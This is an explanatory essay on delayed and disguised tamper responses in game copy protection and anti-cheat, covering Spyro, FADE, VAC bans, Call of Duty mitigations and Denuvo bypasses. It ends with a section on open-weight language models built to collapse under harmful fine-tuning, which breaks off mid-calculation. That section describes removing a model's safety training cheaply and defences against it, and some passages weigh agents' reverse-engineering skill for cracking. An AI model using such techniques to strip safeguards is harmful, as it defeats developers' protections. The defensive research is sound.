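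Agents can already read small programs about as well as experts. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that human reverse engineers had analysed in an earlier study. Three of the models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) understood both programs about as well as the ten best humans. They needed around 11 minutes for each, while the humans had taken 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Neither the humans nor the models could run the programs or use a debugger, so the study is relevant to searching code for planted faults but not to tracing a late crash.

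Size is still an obstacle. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, were too large to fit in a model's context even at a million tokens. In a large game, a check, its covert flag and the damage may be far apart, so an agent that can't fit the whole game in its context has to work out which parts to read together.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, found a different limit. They gave nine models debuggers and other standard tools and set them 88 reverse-engineering puzzles. On the hard puzzles, the agents mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what it did, and few of these attempts succeeded with a larger budget or more persistence. Both studies used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate how capable an attacker's model could be by the end of 2026.

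Success at decompilation also doesn't carry over fully to cracking. According to TechSpot, hobbyists who decompile games aim for source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original. An agent can therefore test each attempt automatically and keep going unattended for hours. Volunteers had also spent years on many of these games before agents finished the job. But a copy that matches the original byte for byte includes its protection, with every check and every planted fault. The cracker still has to decide which lines to remove, and has no reference copy of the cracked game to compare the result with. If the altered game runs for ten minutes without crashing, the crack may have worked, or the crash may come later. This delay denies an agent the quick pass-or-fail test that made decompilation suit it so well, although an agent can wait on many machines at once and won't get frustrated.

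An attacker who owns a legitimate copy can feed the same inputs to the original and the altered program and compare memory as both run. In the system that Tan and colleagues built, the pointer is corrupted well before the crash, so a comparison could catch the damage before the program fails. Differences in timing would make the two runs hard to line up, and a covert flag that the program acts on only much later would delay the damage itself. But the delay that Tan and colleagues measured, between the damage and the crash, gives no protection against someone who is watching the data.

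## What do random timing and delayed bans add?

If a tampered program crashes after a delay on every run, a cracker with enough machines can wait for the crash. When the program instead fails at random on only some runs, a test without a failure no longer shows that the crack is complete.

Suppose a cracker has removed every check but one, and the last check crashes the game with probability *p* each time someone plays. If the runs are independent, the incomplete crack gets through *n* test runs without a crash with probability

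(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a tampered program has an independent chance *p* = 0.1 of triggering a response on each run, it passes ten runs 35% of the time. The cracker needs 29 runs to bring that below 5%. For small *p*, the number of runs needed to get below 5% is roughly 3/*p*.

| Chance of a crash per run | Incomplete crack passes ten test runs | Test runs needed to bring its chance of passing below 5% | Player meets at least one crash in 20 sessions |
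|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 35% | 29 | 88% |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 18% |

The 5% is the chance that an incomplete crack would pass. The chance that a crack is incomplete after passing also depends on how likely the cracker thought that was before testing. If the cracker started at even odds, the chance that a check remains is 26% after ten clean runs and about 4.5% after 29.

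The last check is also the hardest to notice, because the game crashes less often as the cracker removes checks. If each check fires on 10% of runs, the game crashes on 41% of runs when five checks remain, but on only 10% when one remains. With five left, six tests are enough to bring the chance of seeing no crash below the same 5%.

Randomness also slows the halving search, which found one offending change among 32 in five runs. A crash still proves that the offending change is among those in place, but a clean run is only weak evidence that it isn't, so each step takes up to 29 runs and the whole search up to 145. A wrong conclusion at any step sends the search into the wrong half. However, the runs within a step are independent, so a cracker with 29 machines can do them all at once and lose almost no time.

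The drawback for the publisher is leniency. At *p* = 0.1, nine out of ten sessions with the pirated copy run normally. Over 20 sessions, 88% of players will see at least one crash, which roughly meets the standard of eventual failure that Tan and colleagues set. But someone who finishes a short game in six sessions has a 53% chance of never seeing a crash, and someone who does see one can restart. With a higher *p*, more pirates see crashes, but the remaining check is easier to find.

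Adding a delay makes testing slower without changing *p*. If the check stays inactive for the first two hours of play, each test takes at least two hours instead of a few minutes, and 29 tests take at least 58 hours of machine time.

### Repeatable runs and thousands of testers

The calculation assumes that each run uses new random numbers. But a program gets these from sources such as the clock, the processor's cycle counter or the exact timing of key presses, and attackers control all of these on their own machines. They can save the state of a virtual machine, restore it, and supply the same readings again. Once they have caught a single crash this way, they can reproduce it on every run, as they could with an ordinary bug.

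The attacker can also vary the readings deliberately. Suppose the program crashes whenever the last digit of the clock is 7. Ten ordinary runs have a 35% chance of missing the crash, but ten runs that each use a different last digit are certain to trigger it. The attacker must know or guess which reading matters. Ten clean runs from the same saved state with the same readings can mislead a careless tester, because they give no more evidence than one.

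Once the cracker releases the copy, every user who plays it is also testing it. If 1,000 people play one session each, and the chance of a crash per session is *p* = 0.1, about 100 of them will see a crash. At *p* = 0.001, a single tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a crash, but 10,000 players will see around ten crashes after one session each. If they complain, the cracker learns that the crack is incomplete, though not where the remaining check is.

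The complaints may take a while to stand out, since players also report crashes caused by ordinary bugs and bad drivers. That delay could gain the publisher some days during the weeks when a game earns most of its money. But during those days people are playing a pirated copy that works most of the time, so the publisher gains less than if the cracker had been unable to release anything.

### The crack as a walk through the program

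Dedić and colleagues use randomness when the publisher builds the program. Their tool randomly picks which fragments hold copies of the licence check and which *s* fragments each tamper check covers. It also rearranges the program so that the order in which fragments run is hard to predict. As before, the program responds only after *f* checks have failed, each with all *s* of its fragments changed.

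They estimate the cracker's work by modelling the attack as a game on a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a fragment of the program, and a line joins two fragments if execution can pass between them. A run of the program is a walk from point to point in which every step is random.

At each point, the cracker can alter the fragment or leave it alone. If they leave a copy of the licence check unaltered, the program stops, because they have no licence. If they alter too many fragments, *f* checks fail, the program crashes, and they have to start again. They can also guess which *s* fragments belong to one check, and a correct guess disables that check. The cracker wins by keeping the program running for a set number of steps.

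The paper works out a case in which every fragment contains the licence check, the checks detect every alteration, and the program crashes when half of the checks have failed. If the cracker has altered a share *μ* of the fragments, about *μˢ* of the checks have failed. With *s* = 5, half of them have failed when *μ*⁵ = 0.5, so *μ* ≈ 0.87. The program crashes only after the cracker has altered about 87% of the fragments, so the cracker learns almost nothing from the crash about which five fragments belong together.

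A cracker could run the program many times and keep a score for every possible group of five fragments, adding one each time the program crashes while all five are altered. The groups that make up real checks should score slightly higher. But a program with 1,000 fragments has about 8 trillion such groups, and each crash adds to the scores of about half of them. Dedić and colleagues put the work at the order of *nˢ* for *n* fragments in groups of *s*, so it grows exponentially with *s*.

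A cracker could also keep only the fragments altered in every one of several crashes, hoping that the same check failed each time. Each extra crash narrows the search, but also makes it more likely that the cracker has discarded part of the check they want. The paper estimates that a cracker who accepts a 50% chance of success can shrink the search by at most a factor of 16, which helps little when there are trillions of possibilities.

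The estimate depends most on the assumptions that the cracker can't recognise a check from the surrounding code and can't disable one without identifying all *s* of its fragments. If either is false, the cracker doesn't need to play the paper's game. The paper also assumes that execution resembles a random walk, but a real video game's main loop runs the same functions dozens of times a second, and the cracker can return to them whenever they like.

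The game also doesn't let the cracker remove the code that causes the crash, or save a run and repeat it, as real attackers can. Dedić and colleagues propose the threshold partly as a defence against repeated runs, but the game doesn't test that defence.

The researchers describe their assumptions as idealised and the result as a heuristic estimate. They say similar bounds hold if only part of the program contains the licence check, or if the cracker chooses some of the steps, but give no details. The model is a good argument for making each check depend on several distant fragments. Publishers can't yet use it to predict how many weeks a product will last, though the researchers hoped such models would eventually make that possible.

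### Waiting for repeated failures

A threshold can also protect honest users from false positives. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (Morse and Kozsik, 2026) describes a program that checksums its own code with a routine that rewrites itself as it runs. Each intermediate result helps determine which arithmetic operation comes next. An attacker who wants to hide a change can imitate the routine with ordinary code, but a faithful imitation took about 90 times as long in the paper's tests. The program therefore times each check and treats a slow one as a sign of tampering.

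Checks can also be slow without tampering, because the operating system regularly interrupts one program to run another. Morse and Kozsik roughly estimate from 10,000 runs on a laptop that these interruptions disturbed 3% of checks. Their design therefore raises the alarm over timing only after *k* slow checks in a row, but raises it at once for a wrong checksum.

If the disturbances were independent and the program ran one check a second, the average wait for a false alarm would be as follows:

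| Slow checks in a row before the alarm (*k*) | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 seconds |
| 2 | 19 minutes |
| 3 | 11 hours |
| 4 | 15 days |
| 5 | 16 months |

Each extra check delays a genuine alarm by only one second, but the real intervals would be shorter than those in the table because disturbances cluster. A virus scan can slow a computer for minutes, making several checks in a row late on a machine that nobody has tampered with. The publisher would have to measure the real intervals on customers' computers.

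A higher *k* also lets the attacker run the imitation for longer without being caught. With *k* = 5, they can run it for four checks, restore the original code, let one check pass on time, and start again. Morse and Kozsik therefore assume that a change persists through the next *k* checks, and don't claim to catch one that the attacker undoes earlier.

No value of *k* helps if the attacker controls the clock. They can replay readings recorded during an unmodified run, so that every check appears to finish on time. Morse and Kozsik gave computer-checked proofs that, in their model, any modified code the program executes eventually triggers an alarm, provided that several assumptions hold, including that the clock is accurate. They also proved that an attacker with kernel access can defeat the scheme by breaking that assumption alone. The pirates who bypass Denuvo with a kernel driver already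 have that access, so a program would need a time source outside their machine.

### Bans that come days later

Online games have such an outside party, because players have to connect to a server. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, makes an anti-cheat system called VAC that scans a player's computer for known cheats, such as programs that aim for the player. According to *Goals and methodology*, Valve's documentation for game developers as of 2024, VAC marks an account when it finds a cheat but deliberately delays the ban by a few days. Valve says it does this to make it hard for cheaters to know whether VAC is currently detecting a particular cheat.

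Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a page on a Valve-hosted wiki, adds that the delay varies, usually from a few days to a week, and was meant to catch as many cheaters as possible. An immediate ban would warn other customers of the same cheat on the first day. With a delay, they keep using it and VAC marks their accounts too, so Valve can ban them together.

Suppose a cheat's developer releases a new version every day, and bans arrive between two and seven days after detection. When an account that has used every version is banned, any of six versions could be the one that VAC detected. The developer can find out which by testing each version on a separate account, but still has to wait a week before trusting a version, and loses an account whenever VAC detects one. According to Valve, a banned player who wants to return has to create a new account and buy the game again. This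 costs much less if the game is free.

Valve also won't tell players which program caused a ban, because only cheat developers would benefit, according to its support page *I've been VAC banned*. MCV's *The fight against cheaters continues* reported that Valve's anti-cheat team decided against automatically detecting players who spin impossibly fast, because cheat developers could find the limits of a fixed rule and stay just inside them. The team instead trained a classifier, which it planned to keep retraining, and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers.

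Delaying a ban harms other players. A cheater who plays five ten-person matches a day for a week can spoil 35 matches, each for nine other people, whereas a delayed crash in a pirated game gives the pirate at most some free play. Valve no longer relies on delay alone. In *Counter-Strike 2*, a newer system called VAC Live cancels the match when it detects a cheater, according to Valve Developer Community. This protects the other players, but it also lets a cheat's developer learn much sooner whether the cheat escapes detection.

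A delayed ban is much harder to defeat than a delayed crash because it relies on a server. The cheater can restore a virtual machine to its state before the scan, but Valve's record of the account stays the same. Setting the computer's clock forward doesn't bring the ban any sooner, and the computer contains no response code to delete, because the game server keeps banned players out.

Cheaters can still interfere with detection, because the scan runs on their own computers. If a cheat hides from the scan, the server has nothing to act on. Blocking the scan is riskier, because Valve advises developers to remove players whose computers don't respond to VAC's challenges. None of this protects a single-player game, which a pirate can play without contacting the server, and Valve states that VAC does nothing for such games.

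Delay and secrecy hurt players whom Valve bans by mistake. They learn of the ban days after whatever caused it, can't find out which program was responsible, and can't appeal, although Valve says it removes incorrect bans after investigating. In one case, Steam updated a file of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* after the game had loaded it, and VAC flagged the mismatch as cheating. Valve banned more than 12,000 players, then reversed the bans and gave each player two copies of another game, one of them to give away. Valve could reverse the bans because they were entries in its own records. If a publisher finds that a delayed crash is triggered by mistake, it has to send every customer a corrected program.

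## Did hidden punishments in games delay cracks?

A single-player game can't rely on a server to punish pirates, so the tamper response has to run in the pirate's own copy. *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (Dodd, 2001) describes one such response in unusual detail. Gavin Dodd was the Insomniac Games programmer who protected *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, a PlayStation game in which the player collects eggs and gems to open new levels. Crackers had broken the copy protection of the previous game, *Spyro 2*, in a little over a week. They took more than two months to release a working crack of *Year of the Dragon*, and another month for the European version.

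### The protection in *Spyro*

*Spyro 2* checked only that it was running from an original disc. *Year of the Dragon* kept that check and added what Dodd calls crack protection, which looks for changes to the game. The disc check needed exclusive use of the CD drive for about ten seconds, too long to repeat whenever a level loaded, so it ran only once, at the start. The new checks read the code in memory, not the disc, so Dodd could put them anywhere in the game.

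The checks were checksums, and Dodd wrote the calculation out in full at each place instead of calling a shared function, so that a cracker couldn't disable them all by changing one routine. Anyone free to alter 16 bits of the data can make a 16-bit checksum come out to any value they like. Dodd therefore ran several checksums over the same data, each starting at a different point and skipping ahead by a different amount. An alteration that preserved one checksum would almost certainly have changed another.

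He also used the weakness to protect the checksum. Suppose the checksum is plain addition and the block of data contains 3, 8 and 6. The programmer wants to store the expected total, 50, inside the same block, but that brings the sum to 67. Adding −17 as filler brings it back to 50. A cracker who replaces the stored total also changes the data the checksum covers, so the new total is wrong too.

The game loaded its code in sections called overlays, which checked one another. When an overlay found a change, it altered data in the core of the game so that every later checksum failed too. The altered data served as a covert flag, like the one Tan and colleagues later described.

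The game had four layers of protection, including the disc check, and they took effect at different points. The disc check stopped a copied game very early. Once a cracker had removed it, the game seemed to work, but most of the damage happened in levels that weren't on the screen. Eggs and gems went missing from those levels until the player could no longer make progress. Less often, the game corrupted callbacks, the stored addresses of functions it calls when a particular event occurs, and then crashed in odd ways. The European version changed language at random. A fairy who normally gives the player advice announced that the game was a modified copy.

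Dodd assumed that crackers don't play much of the games they crack, and release the result once they are past the protection they know about. Several did release patches that didn't work. On forums about copying games, some users blamed the cracking teams, while others, who had seen nothing go wrong, insisted that the broken cracks were fine. Players whose copies malfunctioned could also suspect a badly burned disc. A cracker who relied on players' complaints would have learned little, because the reports were contradictory.

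### Why the crack took two months

*Year of the Dragon* went uncracked perhaps seven times as long as *Spyro 2*, but Insomniac had changed several things. The checksums were new, and Dodd had also masked the data on the disc so that crackers couldn't find the protection by searching the files, and added code that behaved differently when paused in a debugger. These changes would have slowed the crackers even if the game had stopped with an error message as soon as a checksum failed. Two games are too few to show how much each change contributed, and the crackers may have worked faster on one for unrelated reasons.

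The broken cracks are better evidence for the hidden responses in particular. Crackers who release a broken crack believe they have finished, and as Dodd points out, nobody works on a crack that nobody thinks necessary. But checks that run late would cause the same mistake, even if they crashed the game as soon as they detected tampering. With hidden damage, players also can't tell where the problem began, or even be sure that the crack is to blame. Dodd gives no dates for the broken cracks, so we can't work out how much of the two months came after the first of them.

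The trick also worked less well the second time. Dodd heard that the crackers play-tested for quite a while before releasing the final version, to avoid being embarrassed again. The testing slowed them down, but a publisher who reuses the method will face crackers who expect it. Dodd says novelty is a large advantage in any protection, whether or not the old version succeeded.

The crackers don't seem to have removed the checksums. Dodd wasn't certain how they did it, but he assumed that the crack skipped the disc check and then restored the original data in memory, so every later checksum would then have passed. Hidden responses can't prevent this, because they start only after a check has failed. The crackers also no longer had to find the checks. They only had to play the game to confirm that it worked properly to the end. Dodd therefore proposed mostly improvements to detection, such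 as running the disc check repeatedly from independent copies of the code, and checking the program files on the disc as well as the code in memory.

The one thing he wanted to change was how much of the game stayed playable with an incomplete crack. He thought he had been a little too cautious. But earlier punishments might have shown the crackers sooner that their first attempt had failed, so he could not simply have made them all start earlier.

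Dodd thought that making a game hard to crack also had a perverse effect. Most crackers do it as a hobby, and a hard game is more fun and brings more prestige to whoever breaks it first. Paradox, the group that made the working crack, even thanked the "Sony coders" for the interesting protection.

### Costs and sales

According to Dodd, most games make 30 to 50% of their total sales in their first two months. The share was about half for *Spyro 2*, counting sales up to December 2000, and 30% for *Syphon Filter*, which came out in the middle of a year. *Year of the Dragon* also reached Europe a month after the United States, so the delay in cracking it kept pirated American copies away from the first European buyers.

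After some months of occasional thought, one programmer spent three to four weeks on the protection, slightly less than 2% of the budgeted programming time. With the protection, each test disc took three hours to prepare instead of about two. Debugging also became harder, because a breakpoint (the marker that tells a debugger where to halt) usually changes the code, which set off the checksums. Dodd ended up debugging the protected versions himself.

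Because the responses looked like bugs, the team needed a separate plan for testing them. Dodd listed every place that could set off the protection, how long it would take, what the effect would be and where to look for it. Testers went to each place in an unmodified copy, waited, and looked for the effect. The team could also build the game without the protection, which Dodd admits did not seem reliable at a few moments.

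Techdirt's *Game Devs Trolling Pirates Goes All The Way Back*, which names the wrong *Spyro* game, rightly objects that nobody knows how many pirates became customers, and doubts that the number justified the effort. Dodd writes that the delay must have reduced the impact of piracy, but he offers no sales comparison, and a pirate who can't get a working copy may play something else. The effort was small, however. If a month of the programmer's time cost $10,000 and each extra copy earned $20, then 500 extra sales, a modest number for a game on the scale of *Spyro*, would have covered it, leaving aside the cost of testers.

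### Six other games

Other developers chose different delays and different degrees of disguise.

| Game | When the trouble starts | What the player sees | Can play continue? | Time to a working crack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dungeon Master* (1987) | Minutes after a failed check | Instability and error messages | For a while | More than a year |
| *Red Alert 2* (2000) | A minute or two into a mission | The player's own army blows up | No | No figure |
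| *Operation Flashpoint* (2001) | Gradually | Poor aim, then worse | Less and less | No figure |
| *Batman: Arkham Asylum* (2009) | At a jump that needs gliding | Batman flaps and falls | Not past that jump | No figure |
| *Serious Sam 3* (2011) | On the first level | A scorpion that nothing can kill | Barely | No figure |
| *Game Dev Tycoon* (2013) | After a few hours | Piracy bankrupts the player's company | Until the money runs out | Not applicable |

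The only figure to compare with Dodd's is for *Dungeon Master*, a role-playing game for the Atari ST. According to Maher (2016), in *A Pirate’s Life for Me, Part 3*, the game took more than a year to crack, when few schemes of the time lasted much longer than a day or two. It checked its disc from about half a dozen places, one of them hidden in the graphics file. After a failed check, the game kept running and became unstable only minutes later. Pirates shared one crack after another that turned out to be broken.

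Again, the game combined its hidden response with another protection. The developer, FTL, had modified its disk-copying machine to record a "fuzzy" bit, which a drive reads sometimes as 1 and sometimes as 0. An ordinary copy contains a normal bit, which reads the same every time. The game read the bit repeatedly and treated the disk as a copy if the value never changed. If a genuine fuzzy bit gives either value with equal probability, the chance that 20 readings all agree is (1/2)¹⁹, about one in 500,000, so the game would rarely mistake an original disk for a copy. No Atari drive could write a fuzzy bit, so pirates couldn't duplicate the disk and had to crack the program.

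FTL sold more than one copy of *Dungeon Master* for every two Atari STs, by Doug Bell of FTL's account at least ten times the share of any other game. Bell, whom Maher quotes, took this as proof that piracy costs developers money and that protection can work. Maher writes that many habitual pirates gave up and bought the game. But *Dungeon Master* was an exceptional game that people badly wanted to play, and we can't tell from its sales how many would have bought it anyway. Maher leans towards calling it a historical aberration. The published accounts are also selective, because developers and historians write about the protections that held, not the hidden responses that crackers removed in an afternoon.

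The military simulation *Operation Flashpoint* took gradual degradation furthest. *Codemasters Declare War Against Pirates* (Thomas, 2001) reproduces the publisher's announcement of FADE, a system that let a counterfeit copy start normally and then degraded it until it was unplayable. Codemasters added FADE as a second layer behind ordinary copy protection. According to the announcement, a similar system in *LMA Manager 2001* led to fewer pirated discs and better sales, but it gives no numbers.

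The developer, Bohemia Interactive, kept using the idea under the name DEGRADE. In PC Gamer's *Bohemia Interactive's CEO on fighting piracy, creative DRM*, Marek Španěl explained that pirates in the later *Arma* games shot less accurately with automatic weapons and occasionally turned into a bird. Asked whether this reduced piracy, he said he couldn't provide any numbers. He reported 100 failed attempts to play online with a pirated copy for every three paying players, but this compares attempts with people, and one pirate can make many attempts. Kotaku wrote in 2011 that no widespread way round FADE had appeared in ten years. If so, the record is impressive, though a working crack may have gone unreported.

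Some developers did not try to keep the punishment hidden. A player of *Arkham Asylum* asked on the forum of its publisher, Eidos, why Batman kept opening his wings without gliding and fell into poison gas. VideoGamer's *Batman bug catches out pirates* quotes an Eidos administrator's reply that this was part of the copy protection and "a bug in your moral code". Kotaku noted that the PC version was not yet on sale. The reply spread widely. Crackers might previously have taken the fall for a glitch, but now they knew that the crack was incomplete and which part of the game to examine.

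*Serious Sam 3*, a shooter by Croteam, used an even blunter punishment. TechSpot described a scorpion on the first level that players can neither outrun nor kill, and added that cracked copies were circulating anyway. MCV's *Croteam sneaks unstoppable enemy into illicit copies of Serious Sam 3* reported that Croteam had not yet commented, and said that one of the pirated versions looked like a deliberate leak. When a pirate complained publicly about a later Croteam game, *The Talos Principle*, the game's publisher congratulated the studio on Twitter, Digital Trends reported.

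Years later, a programmer took an old version of *Serious Sam 3* apart and found subtler effects. General Arcade's *Croteam's "serious" DRM* describes a flag that marks the copy as pirated and a counter that rises as the game reads the flag. When the counter reached a certain value, the game crashed with an uninformative message, but that value varied, and in some cases the crash would never come. The controls reversed after a checkpoint in the first mission, and reassigning the keys helped only for a time. In one mission, the camera could turn to the sky and stay there. Most of the effects depended on a single check, however. A developer can easily add more punishments, but a cracker who satisfies the check they share will avoid them all.

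*Game Dev Tycoon*, a simulation in which players run a game studio, is a different case because it contained no tamper detection. Its developer, Greenheart Games, put an altered copy on a file-sharing site itself, and co-founder Patrick Klug wrote a description in the style of a cracking group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Piracy affects pirates in new Game Dev Tycoon game* quotes the message that appeared after a few hours, in which an employee warns that people are stealing the company's games. The player's studio then ran out of money. Klug told Mc Shea, in *Caught Red-Handed*, that players complained on forums about going bankrupt through piracy because they had not been told they were playing an altered copy.

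The altered copy also sent usage data to Greenheart, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Dev cracks own game to track piracy*. The Mac Observer's *The One About the Game Developer Who Pranked the Pirates* reports that 3,104 people played the altered copy on the first day and 214 played a purchased copy. Such a decoy might delay a real crack by making one look unnecessary, but nobody reported whether it did. It doesn't make the genuine game harder to crack.

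### Faults that look like bad workmanship

A disguised response can damage the publisher's reputation as well as the pirate's game. Pirates had copies of *Titan Quest*, a 2006 role-playing game published by THQ, before it went on sale. The crackers had missed several checks, including one tied to the quest system and one tied to the code that loads scenery as the player walks. Both closed the game if they detected a pirated copy.

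GameBanshee's *Iron Lore Developer on PC Gaming Market* reproduces a forum post in which Michael Fitch, a creative director at THQ, described what happened next. Days before release, people were complaining that the game was buggy and crashed as they came out of the first cave, where there was a security check. Some reviewers had no problems themselves but mentioned online reports of crashes. Fitch thought the overall effect was hard to measure. He wondered how many people had pirated the game because they had heard it didn't work and didn't want to risk their money on it.

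Fitch maintained that legitimate copies didn't crash. He described one loud critic with a shop-bought copy whose problem turned out to be outdated firmware on his computer. MobyGames' *Titan Quest* entry states that the check also misfired for some legitimate players, but gives no source. Fitch wasn't in a good position to rule this out, because once a game has a reputation for crashing, it's easy to dismiss a legitimate player's complaint as coming from a pirate.

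When Fitch's post appeared in March 2008, some readers objected that a message telling players why the game had closed would have prevented the whole affair (GameWatcher, 2008). They were probably right, but the message would also have shown crackers at once that a check remained. The crackers would hardly have needed that help, since every player crashed at the same cave. *Titan Quest* therefore had the drawbacks of both designs, because its crash was regular enough to help crackers and, without an explanation, could also mislead customers.

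Codemasters had partly solved this problem in 2001. *Operation Flashpoint* displayed the line "Original discs don't FADE" during installation, so anyone whose game later degraded had a reason to suspect the disc. The notice appeared in every copy, so it gave crackers no clue about whether a particular crack had worked. Even so, players of pirated copies of *Take On Helicopters*, a later Bohemia game, reported the degradation as a fault on the official forums, according to Game Developer. An honest buyer whose copy was wrongly flagged would also read the notice as an accusation.

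### Honest buyers

*Red Alert 2*, a strategy game by Westwood Studios, is the clearest case of hidden punishment reaching paying customers. In *Copy Protection*, a thread on the publisher EA's forum, CrazyCanuck739 reported buying the game from EA's own online shop and seeing everything blow up in every match. In a similar thread, *Playing RA2 and everytime I load mission, everything blows up*, a reply to MaxGueveraX5452 blamed a "malfunctioning leftover of Westwood's copy protection". It explained that the re-released collection sometimes set this off because its installer left out entries the game expected to find.

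Players who still had the old discs reported the same problem. In *My Units Die After A Minute In Red Alert 2 (C&C TFD)*, a player with original discs blamed newer versions of Windows, which no longer support SafeDisc, the game's disc protection. These diagnoses come from users, not EA, and they differ, but the complaints describe the same symptom and come from people who had paid for the game.

Testing in 2000 could not have revealed this. A test plan like Dodd's checks the protection on the machines of its own day. A PlayStation stays the same, but a PC game may later run on operating systems that did not exist when it was tested. The benefit of a delayed crack falls mostly in the first few months, but a tamper response left in the program can punish buyers for decades, so publishers have a good reason to remove it once the early sales are over. General Arcade found that the current Steam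 version of *Serious Sam 3* no longer contains Croteam's protection. Bohemia's practice was to remove conventional copy protection not too long after release, although Španěl did not say the same of DEGRADE.

### Altered play for cheaters

Activision, which publishes the online shooter *Call of Duty*, now alters the game for cheaters. Its anti-cheat team, Ricochet, calls these measures mitigations. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty now makes cheaters' weapons vanish* explains that *Damage Shield* makes a cheater's shots do almost no harm. *Disarm* takes away the cheater's weapons, and *Cloaking* makes honest players invisible to the cheater. According to Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023), keeping cheaters in the game before banning them lets the team study their software and improve its detection, while the cheaters are busy and can't hurt anyone.

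This avoids the spoiled matches that Valve's delayed bans allow. How well it hides detection from cheaters depends on the mitigation. Someone whose bullets stop working will soon guess why. Dot Esports' *Call of Duty's RICOCHET anti-cheat team confirms 'damage shield' technique* reports that clips of cheaters shooting at opponents who wouldn't die had been circulating for weeks before the team confirmed *Damage Shield*.

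*Hallucinations* are better disguised. The game shows the cheater a decoy that copies the movements of a real player in the match and gives the cheat software the same kind of data a real player would. The team also places decoys near suspected players to detect cheating. Honest players can't see the decoys, so anyone who aims at one is probably using a cheat, and the test looks fairly safe for innocent people.

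The team abandoned another mitigation, *Quicksand*, which slowed cheaters down and sometimes scrambled their controls. It had worked well in testing, but an enemy moving very slowly distracted everyone else in the match, a problem that single-player games don't have.

Activision maintains that mitigations can't affect a gunfight between two honest players. The security system runs alongside the game and is supposed to intervene only when it detects an abnormality, not merely because someone plays very well or receives a wave of malicious reports. The progress report gives no false positive rate. It says the team mitigated four players for every one that others reported, and takes this as a sign that detection often comes before any harm. Part of the difference may result from the mitigations themselves, since few people will report an opponent whose shots do no damage.

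According to a post about *Modern Warfare III* published by Blizzard, Activision's sister company, the team often removes cheaters from a match immediately and uses mitigations only sometimes, when it wants to collect information. Call of Duty still lists mitigations as part of its anti-cheat system, which now covers *Black Ops 7*. Like Valve's bans, much of that system runs on the company's servers, whereas every check and punishment in *Spyro* was on the disc that the pirates had.

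### Game protection in 2025 and 2026

Denuvo has been the dominant copy protection for single-player PC games for the past decade. At first it delayed cracks much longer than Dodd had. Futter (2016), in *Game Piracy Isn’t Dead, But It Is On Life Support*, reported that crackers took five weeks to break *Dragon Age: Inquisition* for some computers and ten months for all of them. Some cracks from that period also failed after play had begun. Pirated copies of *Metal Gear Solid V* crashed after the prologue, and *Mad Max* closed when the player opened the small map. Futter doesn't say whether Denuvo had planned these failures or the cracks were just incomplete. Denuvo's sales director told him that the aim was to protect the first weeks of sales, and offered forum posts by pirates who had given up waiting as evidence that the protection was worthwhile.

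That period ended with the bypasses that began in late 2025. HotHardware describes how they give the protection false answers. The crackers Dodd wrote about had done something similar by restoring the original data, and neither method triggers a hidden punishment.

TechSpot reported that pirates had bypassed *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours. By the end of April 2026, they had reportedly defeated Denuvo in practically every single-player game that used it, according to *Denuvo cracked* (Fontana, 2026). The method usually requires pirates to switch off Secure Boot and other Windows defences, which leaves their computers open to malware, as The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken* warns.

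Conventional cracks took longer than bypasses. According to Outlook Respawn, the cracker voices38 needed just over a month to produce the first full crack of a 2026 game. In that case at least, Denuvo still delayed people who tried to remove it, although anyone willing to take the risk could use a bypass during those weeks. The gap was closing by September. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports five releases from voices38 on one day.

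Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, promised updated protection for the affected games, then went to court to identify voices38. Soon afterwards, DenuvOwO, the group that had been releasing dozens of bypasses, announced that it was giving up, as Sobiraj (2026) reported on 28 September in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*.

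## How do AI models built to collapse under harmful fine-tuning work?

A game's own code can check for tampering as it runs on the player's machine, but an open-weight model's weights are only a file of numbers. The attacker chooses the program that reads and trains them, and can avoid any program that contains a check. The developer therefore has to build the tamper response into the weights, and looks for weights that work well as published but stop working when someone trains the model on harmful examples. Such a model has no separate tamper detection, because the harmful training itself damages it.

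Harmful fine-tuning of an unprotected model can be very cheap. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier attack that removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using ten harmful examples and OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### From one blocked task to general collapse

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They wanted a model that people could adapt to useful tasks, but that would be no better than a model with random weights as a starting point for learning one harmful task. They tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with identifying people's gender from short biographies as the harmful task and identifying their profession as the useful one. They did not try to make the whole model fail, though they suggested hidden triggers for self-destruction as a later step.

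Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can overcome that design by training harder or with more data. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in two defences meant to make a model forget harmful knowledge. They trained protected copies of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on 500 harmful examples. The defences slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 training steps the loss on harmful examples was roughly as low as in an undefended model.

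Yi and colleagues argue that selective defences fail because the model's general ability lets it quickly relearn whatever they removed. They conclude that a defence should destroy that ability when someone trains the model for harm. Two failed defences help to explain why researchers turned to general collapse, but they don't prove that every selective defence must fail.

### Opposed gradients

Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM, uses two gradients. The harmful gradient comes from harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and the benign gradient comes from ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers. An attacker moves the weights against the harmful gradient to lower the loss on harmful examples. If the benign gradient points in the opposite direction to the harmful one, the same movement raises the loss on ordinary tasks.

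Suppose a model has only two weights. The harmful gradient is (1, 0), the benign gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), and the attacker's step size is 0.1. One step changes the weights by −0.1 × (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0). To estimate how much each loss changes, multiply its gradient by this movement, weight by weight, and add the results:

- Harmful loss: 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0 = −0.10
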